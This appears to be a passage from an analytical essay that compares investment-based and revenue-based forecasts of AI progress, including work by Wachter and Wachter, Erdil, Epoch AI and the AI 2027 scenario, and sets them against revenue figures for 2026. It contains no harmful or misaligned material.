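*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' spending to infer their expectations. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and about $1.09 trillion in 2027.

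In these models, a company buys equipment until the last dollar's worth is expected to earn just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. A company that suddenly wants far more equipment must therefore expect it to be far more productive. To justify the spending planned for 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add 5 percentage points to economic growth between now and 2030. Further productivity jumps of the same size could raise the total to 58 points, with AI making up 39% of the economy.

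In this model, a company can always raise money at the going rate, so current sales never limit its budget. Weak adoption would reduce investment only if it lowered managers' expectations of future productivity. The model therefore can't show whether OpenAI's trouble raising money matters.

The estimate also assumes that companies bought equipment because they expected it to be productive. If Amazon builds partly to stop Microsoft from getting ahead, as Cahn argues, it might spend just as much with much lower expectations. The 2.7-fold rise would then overstate what the companies believe. Wachter and Wachter also treat 2022 spending as the starting point for AI, although much of it went on warehouses and ordinary cloud services. They note that a smaller starting point would make the implied jump bigger.

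### Forecasts that start from revenue

Some forecasters treat revenue as the best measure of AI progress. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that there is no good benchmark for the ability to do all remote work, meaning any job a person could do from home. He instead estimates how much AI would earn if it did all of that work. These jobs account for about $7.4 trillion of American wages a year. Scaling up to the world, and allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, he estimates that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year.

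Erdil then estimates how long Nvidia's revenue would take to reach that threshold. If it keeps growing exponentially, it takes seven to eight years. If annualised revenue keeps rising by $20 billion every quarter, as it had since early 2023, it takes centuries. He prefers a middle path on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling, which takes around 20 years. He bases this partly on the internet industry, whose revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

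In Erdil's account, the AI industry, unlike GATE's planner, has to earn the money for greater capability. He thinks that AI would need about 10²⁶ operations a second to do all remote work, whereas all Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. Buying enough computing for all remote work would cost around $10 trillion a year even after two decades of falling prices. An economy could afford this only if AI were already doing a large part of its work, so slow adoption would hold back capability. He sees only about a 10% chance of AI researchers speeding up algorithms tenfold without many more chips.

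Erdil also reports that AI revenue per H100-equivalent chip had stayed at roughly $10,000 a year since ChatGPT appeared, despite much better models. OpenAI's later figures fit this fairly well, with annualised revenue of about $15,000 per H100 equivalent at the end of 2024 and $12,000 at the end of 2025. If better models don't raise revenue per chip, revenue can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

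Nvidia's revenue is an odd measure of adoption because a boom built on expectations would raise it just as a boom in useful work would.

In *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI uses AI developers' revenue to check that investors could plausibly pay for the largest models. That revenue had been tripling every year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if the trend continued. The report doesn't estimate how slower revenue growth would affect compute.

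The AI 2027 scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, also has the leading company's revenue tripling each year. One critic objected that this trend seemed to rest on two revenue figures from a single company, OpenAI: $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. A reply defending the scenario conceded that there were only about two years of data, but added that companies' own projections showed similar growth and cited a separate estimate of how the leading company could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027.

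All of these forecasts can now be compared with nearly two more years of data:

| Forecast | What it implied for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, straight line | Nvidia's annualised revenue rises by $80 billion in a year | It rose by more than $230 billion |
| Erdil, exponential | Nvidia's revenue roughly doubles | It more than doubled |
| Epoch AI, tripling | OpenAI and Anthropic reach about $75 billion by the end of October | About $131 billion |
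| AI 2027, tripling from OpenAI's $4 billion | The leader earns $36 billion over the year | OpenAI expects about $35 billion, and Anthropic should pass $50 billion |

Nvidia's revenue growth has not yet slowed as Erdil expected. If revenue doubled every year from its late-2026 pace, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032, at the early end of his exponential forecast. If its growth rate instead began to fall now by 30% with each doubling, revenue would reach that level in the early 2040s, a few years sooner than he predicted.

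The AI 2027 scenario's rule that revenue triples each year has worked well for OpenAI. Tripling from $4 billion in 2024 gives $12 billion in 2025 and $36 billion in 2026, and the company had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and expects about $35 billion in 2026. But this doesn't quite answer the critic, because OpenAI's growth has slowed each year, from about 4-fold in 2024 to 3.3-fold in 2025 and an expected 2.7-fold in 2026, and a constant tripling happens to be close to the average. If the multiple falls by the same proportion again, OpenAI's 2027 revenue will be about $77 billion, well below the $105 billion it has told investors to expect.

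Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has sped up over the same period, because Anthropic grew from a small company to the larger of the two. A forecast for OpenAI alone would have missed this, and a forecast based on Anthropic's growth in early 2026 would have been far too high by the autumn. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October. To reach $100 billion by mid-2027, Anthropic needs to grow by less than 25%, while OpenAI would have to double. Anthropic managed that much growth in the three months before October.
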